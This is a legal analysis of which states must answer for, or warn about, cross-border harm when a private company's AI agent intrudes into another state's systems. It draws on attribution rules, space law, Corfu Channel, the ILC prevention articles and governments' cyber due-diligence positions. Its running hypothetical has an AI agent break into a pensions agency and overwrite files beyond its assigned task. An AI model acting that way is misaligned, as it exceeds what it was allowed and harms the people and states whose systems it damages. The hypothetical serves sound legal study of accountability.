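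Now suppose State A's intelligence service hires the company to find out whom State C is paying. An officer names the pensions agency as the target. Officials approve the plan, watch the run from the company's office and can halt it. The agent copies the records, then overwrites some files that nobody told it to touch. State C has a good argument under Article 8, because the officer instructed the company to get into the system and damage to files is a fairly ordinary consequence of an intrusion. If the officials' supervision amounted to effective control, State A would be responsible for the overwriting even if they had forbidden it.

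The two break-ins might look identical to State C, because the same kind of agent arrives from the same rented servers and the contract that distinguishes them is probably secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats how a verifier would know whether a company's violation had government backing as an unsolved problem for any future agreement on AI. One of its suggestions is to require reports from cloud providers and host governments, which could reasonably be expected to detect violations on their machines or territory before an international body does. State B might then supply evidence about an operation it had no part in, although its cloud provider's records may identify the customer without showing who gave the customer its orders.

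### The exception in space law

Space law comes much closer to making states automatically responsible for private companies' acts. In the treaty negotiations of the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private business there. They compromised on Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. It also requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites, reproduces the article.

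On the traditional reading of Article VI, a private satellite operator's conduct counts as its state's conduct, without proof that the state instructed or controlled the operator. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* sets out a rival reading, in which states are responsible only for space activities that the general rules already attribute to them. Article VI would then add a duty to supervise private companies without making their acts the state's. The rival reading has some support in the text, which separately mentions "assuring" that national activities comply with the treaty. But under that reading the express reference to non-governmental entities adds rather little, so the traditional reading seems better.

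Liability for damage follows a separate rule. SSI quotes an earlier UN declaration that made three kinds of state liable: one that launches an object, one that procures the launch, and one whose territory or facility is used. The 1972 Liability Convention calls each of them a "launching State". If a company from one country launches a satellite for a customer in another from a site in a third, there can be several launching states. They are liable for damage on the ground even if they were not at fault. When they launch jointly, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they divide it among themselves later.

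The best-known claim under the Convention involved Cosmos 954, a Soviet government satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. Canada also complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it of the re-entry. The liability rule had given the Soviet Union a financial reason to limit the damage, but did not lead it to warn Canada. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding principles under which the launching state should inform the states concerned when a nuclear-powered object malfunctions and may fall to Earth.

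### An AI rule on the space model

If governments copied Article VI for AI, State A would be responsible for the pensions break-in because the company's activity would count as a national activity. State A would have to authorise and keep supervising that activity, so not knowing what the company was doing would be a poor excuse. A version of the launching state rule could also make State B liable for the use of its territory, along with the home state of any foreign customer who had ordered the run. State C could claim from whichever of these states it identified first.

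None of this would determine which state must give the warning. The most useful idea in space law for that is probably in another treaty, the Registration Convention of 1975, which requires launching states to decide jointly which of them will register the object. States A and B could likewise agree, before an agent starts work, which of them would hold its record and warn others if something went wrong.

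The full model seems to have no prominent advocate for its use with private AI companies, though scholars have argued for related schemes. Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) cites damage from space objects as a precedent for making states liable for cross-border harm without proof that they broke international law. But Walton applies the idea to state-sponsored cyber attacks, which leaves out accidents at private laboratories. Tran looks for models for AI liability in nuclear energy, vaccines, finance and environmental law rather than space. Chesterman's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to coordinate states and enforce global red lines.

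There are serious objections to copying the space rules. A rocket launch has a known time and place, and there are only a few hundred orbital launches a year. Chesterman warns that some AI systems may be impossible to link to any one jurisdiction. Published model weights would be especially difficult, since State A could remain liable for copies it cannot find. The Liability Convention also defines damage as injury, loss of life and loss of or damage to property, so a drafter would have to decide whether corrupted files count.

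Cost and rivalry between states are further obstacles to a space-style rule. Tran questions whether governments should use public resources to underwrite private technological risk, and doubts that states in an AI arms race will readily agree to binding liability. The countries with the largest AI companies would face the largest bills. Supporters of the rule could reply that governments faced a similar problem with rockets and passed some of the cost back to companies. The United States, for example, requires commercial launch operators to carry insurance. That is a fair answer for companies a government can license, but it doesn't help much with a copied model.

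Liability could also discourage states from giving warnings, because a notice from State A would help State C prove its claim. An AI treaty that made states pay for harm caused by private companies would need to keep warnings separate from blame, as Annex 13 does with accident investigations, or perhaps reduce the liability of states that warn early.

### When attribution fails

Without such a treaty, State C will usually fail to attribute a private laboratory's accident to State A, but it can still complain about what State A's own officials did or failed to do. In the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the Court refused to attribute the Srebrenica killings to Serbia, but held that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers, knew of the serious risk and did nothing to stop them.

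That duty came from the Genocide Convention. State C would need to find a duty that covers AI harm, such as a general duty to prevent cross-border damage or to warn of it. If it found one, the silence of state or local officials could breach it, as could that of national officials. In 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national. The Court added that Arizona's governor had to act in conformity with the United States' international undertakings. In the same way, if California's Office of Emergency Services received a company report about a danger to State C and did not pass it on, the United States would be responsible for that failure.

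## The general duty to prevent harm and warn other states

None of the accident treaties covers the pensions case, so State C would have to rely on customary international law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they accept them as law. The duty to prevent cross-border harm, and in some circumstances to warn of it, grew out of disputes about smoke, sea mines, pulp mills and a road. Depending on the case, the judges based the duty on territory, jurisdiction or what a government knew.

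### Smoke from the Trail smelter

A privately owned lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide into the US state of Washington, where it damaged crops and timber. The United States took up the farmers' complaint and agreed with Canada to send it to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The International Court of Justice still treats this award as the first recognition of a duty to prevent cross-border environmental harm.

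Canada was responsible because the smelter was on its territory. The tribunal did not need to find that Canadian officials controlled the smelter. They undoubtedly knew about the fumes, which the two governments had been arguing over for years. In a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, the tribunal held that Canada had to ensure that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's international obligations.

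Despite its fame, the Trail Smelter award gives State C limited support. Canada had agreed to pay for the earlier damage before the tribunal sat, so the two sides hardly disputed whether a state had to pay for damage caused by a private plant. The tribunal dealt with stopping the fumes and compensating for the damage, and it laid down no duty to warn. If a court did apply the award to the pensions case, the closest equivalent to the smelter would be the data centre in State B.

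### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Albanian part of the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain said 44 people died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, the British navy swept the channel and cut loose 22 moored mines. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the Court found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge.

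Britain won anyway, because Albania had given no warning. The Court held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, about an unlawful act there. But because that control keeps the victim from collecting evidence, the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt.

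The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania had been watching the channel so closely that its coastal guns had fired at two British cruisers in May. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest one was 500 metres from the shore. The Court's experts sent out a blacked-out motor vessel on a moonless night and could see and hear it from an Albanian lookout post at a monastery.

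Albania therefore had to tell shipping in general about the minefield and warn the approaching warships. The Court accepted that a general notice might have been impossible if the mines had been laid only the night before. Albania could still have warned the ships directly, because its lookouts reported them at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court later ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000.

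Albania's liability depended on its knowledge of the mines, and territory mattered mainly because it helped to prove that knowledge. Albania was liable for failing to warn, whoever had laid the mines, so this ruling comes closest of these to requiring the warning State C wanted. State A could likewise be at fault for failing to warn of the break-in, even though international law does not treat the break-in as State A's own act.

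State B, however, has no lookout posts over its data centres, and its officials would learn nothing from a few hours of encrypted traffic from a rented machine. A court could hardly infer that they must have known. State A's knowledge would be easier to prove if the company had sent its regulator a dated report. If State C suspects both governments but can prove nothing, it can at least ask them for an explanation. The Court said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and can't simply reply that it knows nothing.

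State C would take a legal risk by collecting the evidence itself. Britain had swept the mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure them as evidence, and the Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. State B could make a similar complaint if State C broke into its servers to copy the agent's logs.

The Court gave three grounds for the duty to warn: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The appeal to humanity is persuasive when lives are at stake, as they would be if the agent had entered a hospital's network, but less persuasive for pension files. The freedom of maritime communication has no obvious counterpart here. That leaves the obligation about territory. State C could invoke it against State B, where the servers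 are, and perhaps against State A, where the company's staff launched the agent from an office. State C would also have to show that the break-in violated its rights as a state, and governments disagree about when an intrusion into a computer does that.

Another reason for caution is that the Court never had to defend the duty against a government that denied it, because Albania's lawyer had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships.

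### Pulp mills, a road and notice in advance

Two later cases concerned a different kind of notice, which a state gives before a project starts. In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms the border with Argentina. Argentina had strenuously objected, according to Payne (2010) in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. A 1975 treaty required both countries to inform a joint river commission of such plans, and Uruguay had issued its permits for this mill and a second one too early.

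In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate but not its substantive duties to protect the environment. Argentina got a declaration of the breach, and the mill kept running. A state can therefore breach a duty to notify even if nobody proves any harm, but the state that brings the case may win little more than a declaration.

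The companies had given the river commission information about the mills, and Uruguay cited this in its defence. The Court held that information from the companies could not replace the notice that Uruguay owed. By the same reasoning, in the pensions case, an email from the AI company to the pensions agency would not fulfil State A's duty to notify, if State A had one.

Uruguay's duty to inform came from the treaty, but the Court also described the customary duty behind it. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities in its territory, "or in any area under its jurisdiction", from causing significant damage to another state's environment. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, reads the judgment as linking notice of new projects to this customary duty of due diligence. Territory mattered most in this case because the mills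 stood on Uruguayan soil, but the reference to jurisdiction could also cover a company whose machines are abroad.

In 2015 the same court ruled on two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* concerned Nicaragua's activities in the border area. In *Nicaragua v. Costa Rica*, Nicaragua complained that sediment from a road Costa Rica had built was washing into the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. The Court said that a state must first check whether a planned activity carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must assess the environmental impact, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the state that could be harmed.

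Costa Rica broke international law by building the road without an assessment, even though Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm. Costa Rica was responsible because the project was on its own territory and posed a risk that it should have examined, even if it didn't know that the risk was real. The Court saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica had also breached a customary duty to notify, because it had already found that Costa Rica never made the assessment.

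This sequence is hard to apply to AI. Costa Rica knew which country was across the river, but State A could not have known to consult State C in particular before the company launched an agent that might reach almost any computer in the world.

### Private companies in the 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its fullest account so far of what due diligence requires, in an advisory opinion on climate change that the UN General Assembly had requested. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts take them seriously as statements of the law. The Court held that the duty to prevent harm extends to the climate, which every state's emissions affect. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another.

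The opinion requires states to have effective laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to regulate "public and private operators" within their jurisdiction or control. According to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), inadequate regulation of private actors may breach a state's obligations. The breach would be the state's own failure to regulate, so there is no need to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

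How much a state must do depends on how likely and serious the harm is and on the state's resources. Non-binding standards can also help define what is reasonable. The Court included risk assessment, precaution and "notifying and consulting other States, as appropriate" among the elements of due diligence.

Here the duty depends on jurisdiction or control, and ignorance is a much weaker excuse than it was in 1949. Albania had to disclose what it knew, but under the opinion states should also seek the scientific information they need. A similar rule for AI would put pressure on State A to require companies to report. Once a report arrived, State A would have the kind of knowledge that obliged Albania to warn the ships. Combining the two rulings in this way is probably State C's best argument that the developer state has a duty.

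State A can reasonably reply that the Court was writing about the environment, and a pensions database is not part of the environment. State C could answer, correctly, that the Court itself traces the duty to the Corfu Channel case, which had nothing to do with pollution. But the demanding requirements, such as impact assessments and constant monitoring, developed in environmental cases and with the support of many environmental treaties, and AI has no comparable body of treaties. The simpler rule that a government must not withhold what it knows about a serious danger is easier to extend to AI.

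An older case outside environmental law applies due diligence to a private company, and it concerns the place where something was built. During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, which took on its guns outside Britain and then attacked the northern states' merchant ships. In 1872 a tribunal ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars for failing to stop the *Alabama* and other such ships. Britain had defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected, in words the International Law Commission quotes, that Britain overlooked its obligation "to amend its laws when they were insufficient".

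On that reasoning, State A could not excuse a failure to act by pleading that it had no AI law. But the *Alabama* case is little more than an analogy, because it concerned a warship and the two governments had agreed beforehand on the neutrality rules the tribunal would apply.

### The "State of origin" in the 2001 articles

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention turn these rulings into more detailed rules. Article 3 requires the State of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least minimise the risk. The State must set up and apply a regulatory framework for private businesses, but it does not have to run their operations itself. The Commission gives the example of Switzerland, which accepted after a 1986 chemical accident on the Rhine that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

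Article 2 defines the State of origin by where activities "are planned or are carried out". The articles apply to projects before they begin as well as afterwards, so "planned" most likely refers to an activity that has yet to start, not to the place where people planned it. If the company designed the agent's task in State A and ran it in State B, State C therefore probably could not use the word to establish that both are States of origin by territory alone.

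State A's jurisdiction over the company is a sounder basis, but it raises a question that the Commission's commentary leaves open. Territorial jurisdiction prevails when jurisdictions compete, while every state must comply when they are concurrent, and the commentary does not explain how to tell the two cases apart. A more helpful draft of the commentary, from June 2001, described places where several states may exercise "particular jurisdictions that are not incompatible", such as a stretch of sea where a coastal state and other states each have jurisdiction. The final text omits that explanation.

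If compatibility is the test, States A and B both have to comply. State A can order the company to hand over its logs while State B orders the data centre to cut the connection, without either order interfering with the other. The orders would conflict if, for example, State A told the company to keep the servers running as evidence and State B told it to switch them off. State B would then have the stronger claim because the servers are on its territory, but either government could still warn State C.

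The Commission recognises an exception for foreign ships passing through a state's waters, where the flag state must comply instead of the coastal state. The exception exists because international law limits what a coastal state may do to a passing ship. State B could argue that the exception should also cover a foreign company renting machines in a data centre on its territory, but no comparable rule limits what State B may do to that company.

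The definition also mentions "control", but that does not help to identify State A either. The Commission uses the word for a government that holds power without legal title, as South Africa did in Namibia. A company that operates servers remotely does not give its home state that kind of control over them.

### Emergency notice under Article 17

State C would most like to invoke Article 17, which requires the State of origin to notify the states likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means" it has, and to give them all relevant information available. The Commission takes "without delay" to mean immediately upon learning of the emergency. The duty applies whether nature or human conduct caused the emergency, and giving notice does not settle who is liable.

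State A might want to withhold details of the model. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets or intellectual property, but the state must still cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can. The Commission calls this a narrow exception to the articles on advance notice, exchange of information and informing the public. It does not list Article 17, which suggests that a state cannot use secrecy to justify sending no emergency warning at all. State A's warning could plausibly identify the flaw that the agent had used and leave out the model's design.

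The articles also apply only when the risk is great enough. They cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a company's failure to see the danger does not settle the question. Before 2026, State A might have argued that nobody expected an agent collecting public records to break into a government system. That argument would be harder to make after the Medicare incident.

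### Harm through "physical consequences"

These duties apply only to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission added the phrase to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies, such as a change in interest rates that hurts a neighbour's exporters. It was not thinking about software. But its commentary is stricter than that purpose required, because the activity itself must have a physical quality and the harm must result from that quality.

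This makes the articles a poor fit for much of what an AI agent can do.

| What the agent does in State C | Physical consequences? | Do the articles apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies pension records | No. The originals are unchanged, and the harm depends on what people do with the copies. | Almost certainly not |
| Overwrites files, so that payments stop | Doubtful. The disks have changed physically, but the harm comes from the lost information. | Probably not |
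| Floods an online service with requests until it fails | Doubtful. The machines still work once the traffic stops. | Probably not |
| Disables a hospital's equipment and injures patients | Yes, as far as the injuries are concerned. | Arguably |
| Opens a valve at a chemical plant | Yes. A toxic release is the kind of harm the drafters had in mind. | Arguably, and this is State C's best case |

Even in the last two cases, State A could object that running software has no physical quality and that the danger came from the hospital equipment or the chemicals. State C would reply that computers act on the physical world through electrical signals, and that a court should not treat a poisoning differently because software opened the valve.

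State C could also cite the drafting history. The June 2001 draft required the harm to arise "in response to a natural law" and not from "an intervening policy decision". The Commission removed both phrases, which allows a slightly looser reading. But it kept the requirement of a physical quality, and the change is too small to make stolen data a physical consequence.

It also kept the example of stockpiling weapons, which does not entail that somebody will use them in a war but does create a risk that they will explode by accident. The parallel with AI is fairly close. A criminal's misuse of a published model resembles the use of a stockpiled weapon, while an agent that goes wrong by itself is more like the accidental explosion. The articles might therefore suit accidents better than misuse, even if the physical limit disappeared.

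Some scholars favour a wider definition of cross-border harm. Walton includes intangible damage from economic activities and requires a close causal link, but not necessarily a physical one. The difference matters for incidents like the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which Walton describes as destroying 3,000 computers and 800 servers and leaking thousands of confidential documents. Under the 2001 articles, the ruined machines might count as physical harm, but the leak would not. Walton's definition could cover both. But it draws on academic work, so State C would have to persuade a court that states had accepted it as law.

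### Notice after the damage: the 2006 principles

The International Law Commission returned to the subject in 2006 with principles on the allocation of loss, which cover who pays when prevention fails. The principles mainly aim to secure prompt and adequate compensation for victims, and they place liability first on the operator, the person in command or control of the activity when the incident happens. In the pensions case, the operator could be the AI company, or a customer if the customer was running the agent.

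When an incident causes or is likely to cause cross-border damage, Principle 5 requires the State of origin to promptly notify all states affected or likely to be affected of the incident and its possible effects. The State of origin must also make sure that someone takes suitable measures to limit the damage, with the operator's involvement where appropriate. Article 17 is about an emergency in a risky activity, whereas Principle 5 plainly continues to apply once harm has occurred, so State A could not argue that a warning was pointless because the payments had already stopped.

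The 2006 definition of the State of origin refers only to where the activity "is carried out" and doesn't mention planning. This supports reading "planned" in the 2001 articles as a reference to timing. The definition keeps jurisdiction and control as alternatives to territory, so it still covers State A. But the 2006 principles are meant for the same hazardous activities as the 2001 articles, so the limit to physical consequences applies to them too.

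The principles are also only recommendations, but such texts can influence treaties. In February 2006 the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity gave an earlier draft of the principles to experts working on liability for modified organisms, in its *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission*. The treaty that governments adopted in 2010 requires them to make operators report damage to the authorities immediately. An AI treaty could borrow from the principles in the same way.

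### Does the right to life require a warning?

Human rights law is not subject to the physical limit, because it protects people whatever the source of the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues from three premises that states must regulate the development of AI. First, the risk that AI will cause human extinction is generally thought to be above zero, though there is no scientific consensus on how likely it is. Second, the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law. Third, the right to life requires governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

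Each step is open to challenge. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still disagree about the legal content of the precautionary principle, and its argument is about extinction rather than harms such as stopped pensions. Even if a court accepted the whole argument, State A would have to regulate the company, but it could do so thoroughly, with licences, safety tests and compulsory incident reports, without telling State C anything.

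Human rights courts have recognised a duty to warn, but mainly one that a government owes to people in its own territory. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to warn residents of Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus, of deadly mudslides. If State A knew that an agent was about to shut down a hospital in State C, the same reasoning would favour a warning, and the practical way to reach the patients would be through State C's government.

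Human rights law is harder to apply here because the patients are abroad. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that six young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other states, because it found that those states had no jurisdiction over the applicants. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broader view in a 2017 opinion. It held that a state that controls a harmful activity can owe duties to victims across the border, and that states have a duty to notify other states of environmental emergencies. That opinion is the best human rights authority for State C, but it took the notification duty from environmental law, and the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the opinion interprets.

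Human rights law therefore supports a warning when an AI incident endangers identifiable people and State A knows it. It adds very little when the harm is lost files or stolen records. The precautionary principle may help determine when to warn, since a government that accepts it should not wait for proof of harm.

### Which parts are already law

The General Assembly merely "took note" of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). Pemmaraju had guided the work on them as the Commission's special rapporteur. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, dated July 2015, lists no treaty based on the articles. Only some of them restate customary law that already binds states.

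| Rule | Legal status | Use to State C |
|---|---|---|
| A state must not knowingly let its territory serve for acts that violate other states' rights | Settled custom | Good if State A or B knew, though the violation itself is open to dispute |
| A state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to other states' environment | Settled custom, which includes regulating companies | None for damaged files, except by analogy |
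| A state must notify and consult if an assessment confirms a risk of such harm from a planned activity | Custom, according to the Court's 2015 judgment | Little, because State A could not predict the victim |
| A state must give immediate notice of an emergency (Article 17 and Principle 5) | Well supported for environmental emergencies, only a proposal for purely digital ones | Strong if the harm is physical |
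| Territory prevails over competing jurisdictions, and states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply | The Commission's explanation of its own draft | A reasonable argument against both A and B |
| A state must regulate catastrophic risks from AI to protect the right to life | A scholarly argument | Indirect, through company reports |

Under settled custom, State C's best claim is narrow. State C would have to prove that officials in State A or State B knew of the intrusion while a warning could still have helped, and that they did not warn it. The claim doesn't depend on where the company is incorporated, and the location of the servers matters less than when officials learned of the intrusion.

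## What governments say about harmful activity on servers in their territory

Under the *Corfu Channel* rule, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments have argued at the United Nations for more than ten years about whether this rule binds them when the harm comes from a server, mostly with hackers and hostile governments in mind. Their answers matter to State B, which hosts the data centre in the pensions case.

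### Norm 13(c) and who notifies whom

In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for ..." that involve information and communications technologies. An internationally wrongful act is a breach of international law for which a state is responsible. *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the norm to the principle of due diligence.

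The norm doesn't mention warnings. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), from a later group with experts from 25 states including the United States, China and Russia, added guidance on this. Under this guidance, if a state knows that a wrongful act is coming from or passing through its territory, or another state tells it so in good faith, it should take reasonable steps to detect, investigate and deal with the act. The guidance adds, "An affected State should notify the State from which the activity is emanating."

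So State C should notify State B. Under the nuclear and industrial accident treaties, by contrast, the state where the accident starts warns the states it may affect. The UN guidance is closer to the aviation rules, under which the state where an aircraft crashes notifies the states where it was registered and designed. State B should acknowledge State C's notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act occurred. Under norm 13(c) and its guidance, State B is not expected to warn State C on its own initiative.

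This makes sense for hacking, because the victim often notices first and the host government may not know that anything is wrong. In the pensions case, State C could at least trace the intrusion to an internet address in State B. But the company that knows what happened is in State A, and State B isn't expected to pass the notice on under the guidance.

Under the guidance, acknowledging a notice doesn't mean agreeing with it, and a state isn't responsible for an incident merely because it came from its territory. Both points make it easier for State B to cooperate. Another norm, 13(h), covers critical infrastructure, and each state decides what that includes. If State C had designated its pensions system as critical infrastructure, it could also ask State B for help under that norm, provided that an accidental intrusion counts as a "malicious" act.

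### Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). Governments often borrow its wording, although it isn't a treaty or an official NATO position.

Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or territory or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such an operation. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page of its online guide to cyber law, the experts unanimously considered due diligence a binding obligation.

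Infrastructure under governmental control could include a server room at a military base abroad. It would not include machines that a private company rents abroad, so State A does not acquire a duty under this part of Rule 6 just because its company rents them.

The duty also applies only if the state knows about the operation or, in the experts' view, should have known. The experts extended the duty to states that an operation just passes through, but only if those states know of the operation and can take effective action to stop it. Transit states will rarely meet these conditions, because the traffic they see is usually encrypted and would take another route if blocked.

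Companies generally can't commit internationally wrongful acts, so State B could argue that an accident at a private company falls outside norm 13(c). But under the Manual, as CCDCOE explains, a private operation can still come within the due diligence duty if it has serious adverse consequences for another state. In the pensions case, State C could cite the missed payments as evidence of such consequences.

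### Governments that accept a binding duty, and governments that don't

If the duty is binding and State B breaches it, State C can demand reparation. It can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make State B comply. If the norm is only voluntary, State C can protest or do something unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling a diplomat.

The latest UN working group on the subject, open to all member states, met from 2021 to 2025. In *International law*, a chapter on the talks, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) found no consensus on the limits of due diligence or on whether it is legally binding. By their count, 23 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace when the talks began, and 12 more did so before the talks ended. Belgium and Slovenia have since published theirs.

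Most governments that directly address the question accept a binding duty. They include Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The African Union took the same view in a 2024 common position. Thailand did so in 2025, but it limits the duty to states that know of the activity and have the capacity to act.

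The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that the duty is binding. Canada said in 2022 that it was still studying the matter. CCDCOE counts Australia among the states that accept a binding duty, so the two countries in the Medicare incident, Australia and the United States, disagree. China said in 2021 that no state "shall" knowingly allow ICT activities from its territory that undermine "national security or interests". This wording sounds mandatory and could cover much more than violations of another state's rights.

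The British government argued in 2021 that states would not have called the norm non-binding if there were already enough state practice to establish a customary rule. This is a fairly weak argument. The 2021 UN group noted that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other", and Canada has said that agreeing on a voluntary norm doesn't rule out a binding one.

Israel's argument is better. National computer emergency response teams already exchange information about incidents, but Israel says they do so voluntarily, not out of the sense of legal obligation that customary international law requires. Israel also warns against borrowing from environmental law, because states usually control or at least oversee the activities it covers, such as running a power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. A large AI data centre is more like a power plant than most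 of the internet is, since it occupies a known site and often needs permits and a grid connection. But State B, which oversees the building, may not know what its tenants run.

Governments disagree about whether states have a binding duty to act on harmful activity from their territory, but their positions are closer in practice. The US government said in 2021 that a state "must take reasonable steps" once another state notifies it of such activity. New Zealand's government said in *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) that it is "not yet convinced" that a binding duty exists, but it expects a state that receives a credible notification to respond in proportion to its capacity. Giving notice would therefore help State C with governments on both sides.

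### Must the host state warn the victim?

Most position papers are about stopping harmful activity, and only a few discuss telling the victim. The table gives the clearest statements about telling the victim, along with some positions that don't require it.

| Government | Is the duty binding? | What it says about informing or responding to the affected state |
|---|---|---|
| Austria (2024) | Yes | The host must at least inform the injured state |
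| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | Notifying the victim state is an example of diligent behaviour |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Yes | Due diligence "might" include a duty to inform and cooperate |
| Estonia (2021) | Yes | Warning and sharing data are among the steps a state could take |
| Italy (2021) | Yes | The host should share relevant information, but has no general obligation to |
| Thailand (2025) | Yes, with knowledge and capacity | Refers to preventing, mitigating or ending the activity, not to informing the victim |
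| New Zealand (2025) | Not convinced | Expects a proportionate response to a credible notice |
| United States (2021) | Has not found the practice to support it | The host must take reasonable steps once notified |
| Israel (2020) | No | Response teams exchange information voluntarily |

Austria and Italy both accept a binding duty of due diligence but disagree about whether it requires a state to give warning. State C therefore can't assume that every government that considers the duty binding would support its complaint that State B gave no warning.

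Costa Rica's position would also help State C overcome the limit to "physical consequences" in the International Law Commission's articles. Costa Rica believes the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm also covers non-physical harm, including harm caused through ICTs. The Czech Republic and the Netherlands also accept that due diligence in cyberspace applies even when the harm is not physical.

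Some governments' positions could also apply to State A. Ireland's version of the duty covers operations from a state's territory "or by persons within its jurisdiction", and the Dutch version covers cyber activities by persons in a state's territory as well as the use of networks there. If the company's staff started the agent from an office in State A, both versions would arguably apply. State A could then have the same duty as State B, because the staff were in State A and the servers were in State B.

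To prove a custom, State C needs to show both what governments accept as law and how they act when an incident happens. A position paper can show only the first. Austria's paper is good evidence that Austria believes a host must inform the victim, but no evidence that Austria has ever done so. Thailand describes its own paper as legal interpretation that creates no new obligations for it. Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect*, similarly finds that the effect of the eleven norms depends mainly on what governments do to implement them.

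Governments also write these papers with their own interests in mind. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in the related debate on sovereignty, where a strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but a looser one leaves it freer to carry out its own cyber operations abroad. A government with many large data centres has a similar reason to be cautious about accepting a binding duty of due diligence, because it would then have more requests to answer.

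### A data centre in State B

At the time of the pensions break-in, State B's government doesn't know what the data centre's tenants are running, but it has probably done nothing wrong so far. The 2021 UN guidance does not expect states to monitor all ICT activity in their territory. Austria, Ireland and Norway agree, even though all three accept a binding duty.

State C might argue that State B should have known about the operation. The most useful test for this is Norway's, which is whether a state would have become aware of the operation "in the normal course of events". Norway considers this more likely if the operation used well-known, easily detected malware than if it used something sophisticated and new. State B would struggle to notice an agent that finds a new flaw and sends ordinary-looking web requests. New Zealand would not apply this test, since it thinks any binding duty should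 require actual knowledge.

Ireland says a state must also act beforehand if it knows of an identifiable risk, but its example is people who intend to carry out potentially harmful cyber activities. That example fits a criminal gang better than a company whose AI agent was supposed to collect public records.

Once State C sends a notice with a time and an internet address, State B has a credible report. On the Dutch view, State C can ask State B to shut the servers down without first establishing whether any state was behind the intrusion. If State B refused even to investigate, it would be acting much like the state in Austria's example of a breach, which rejects a victim's report about a ransomware gang and won't look into it.

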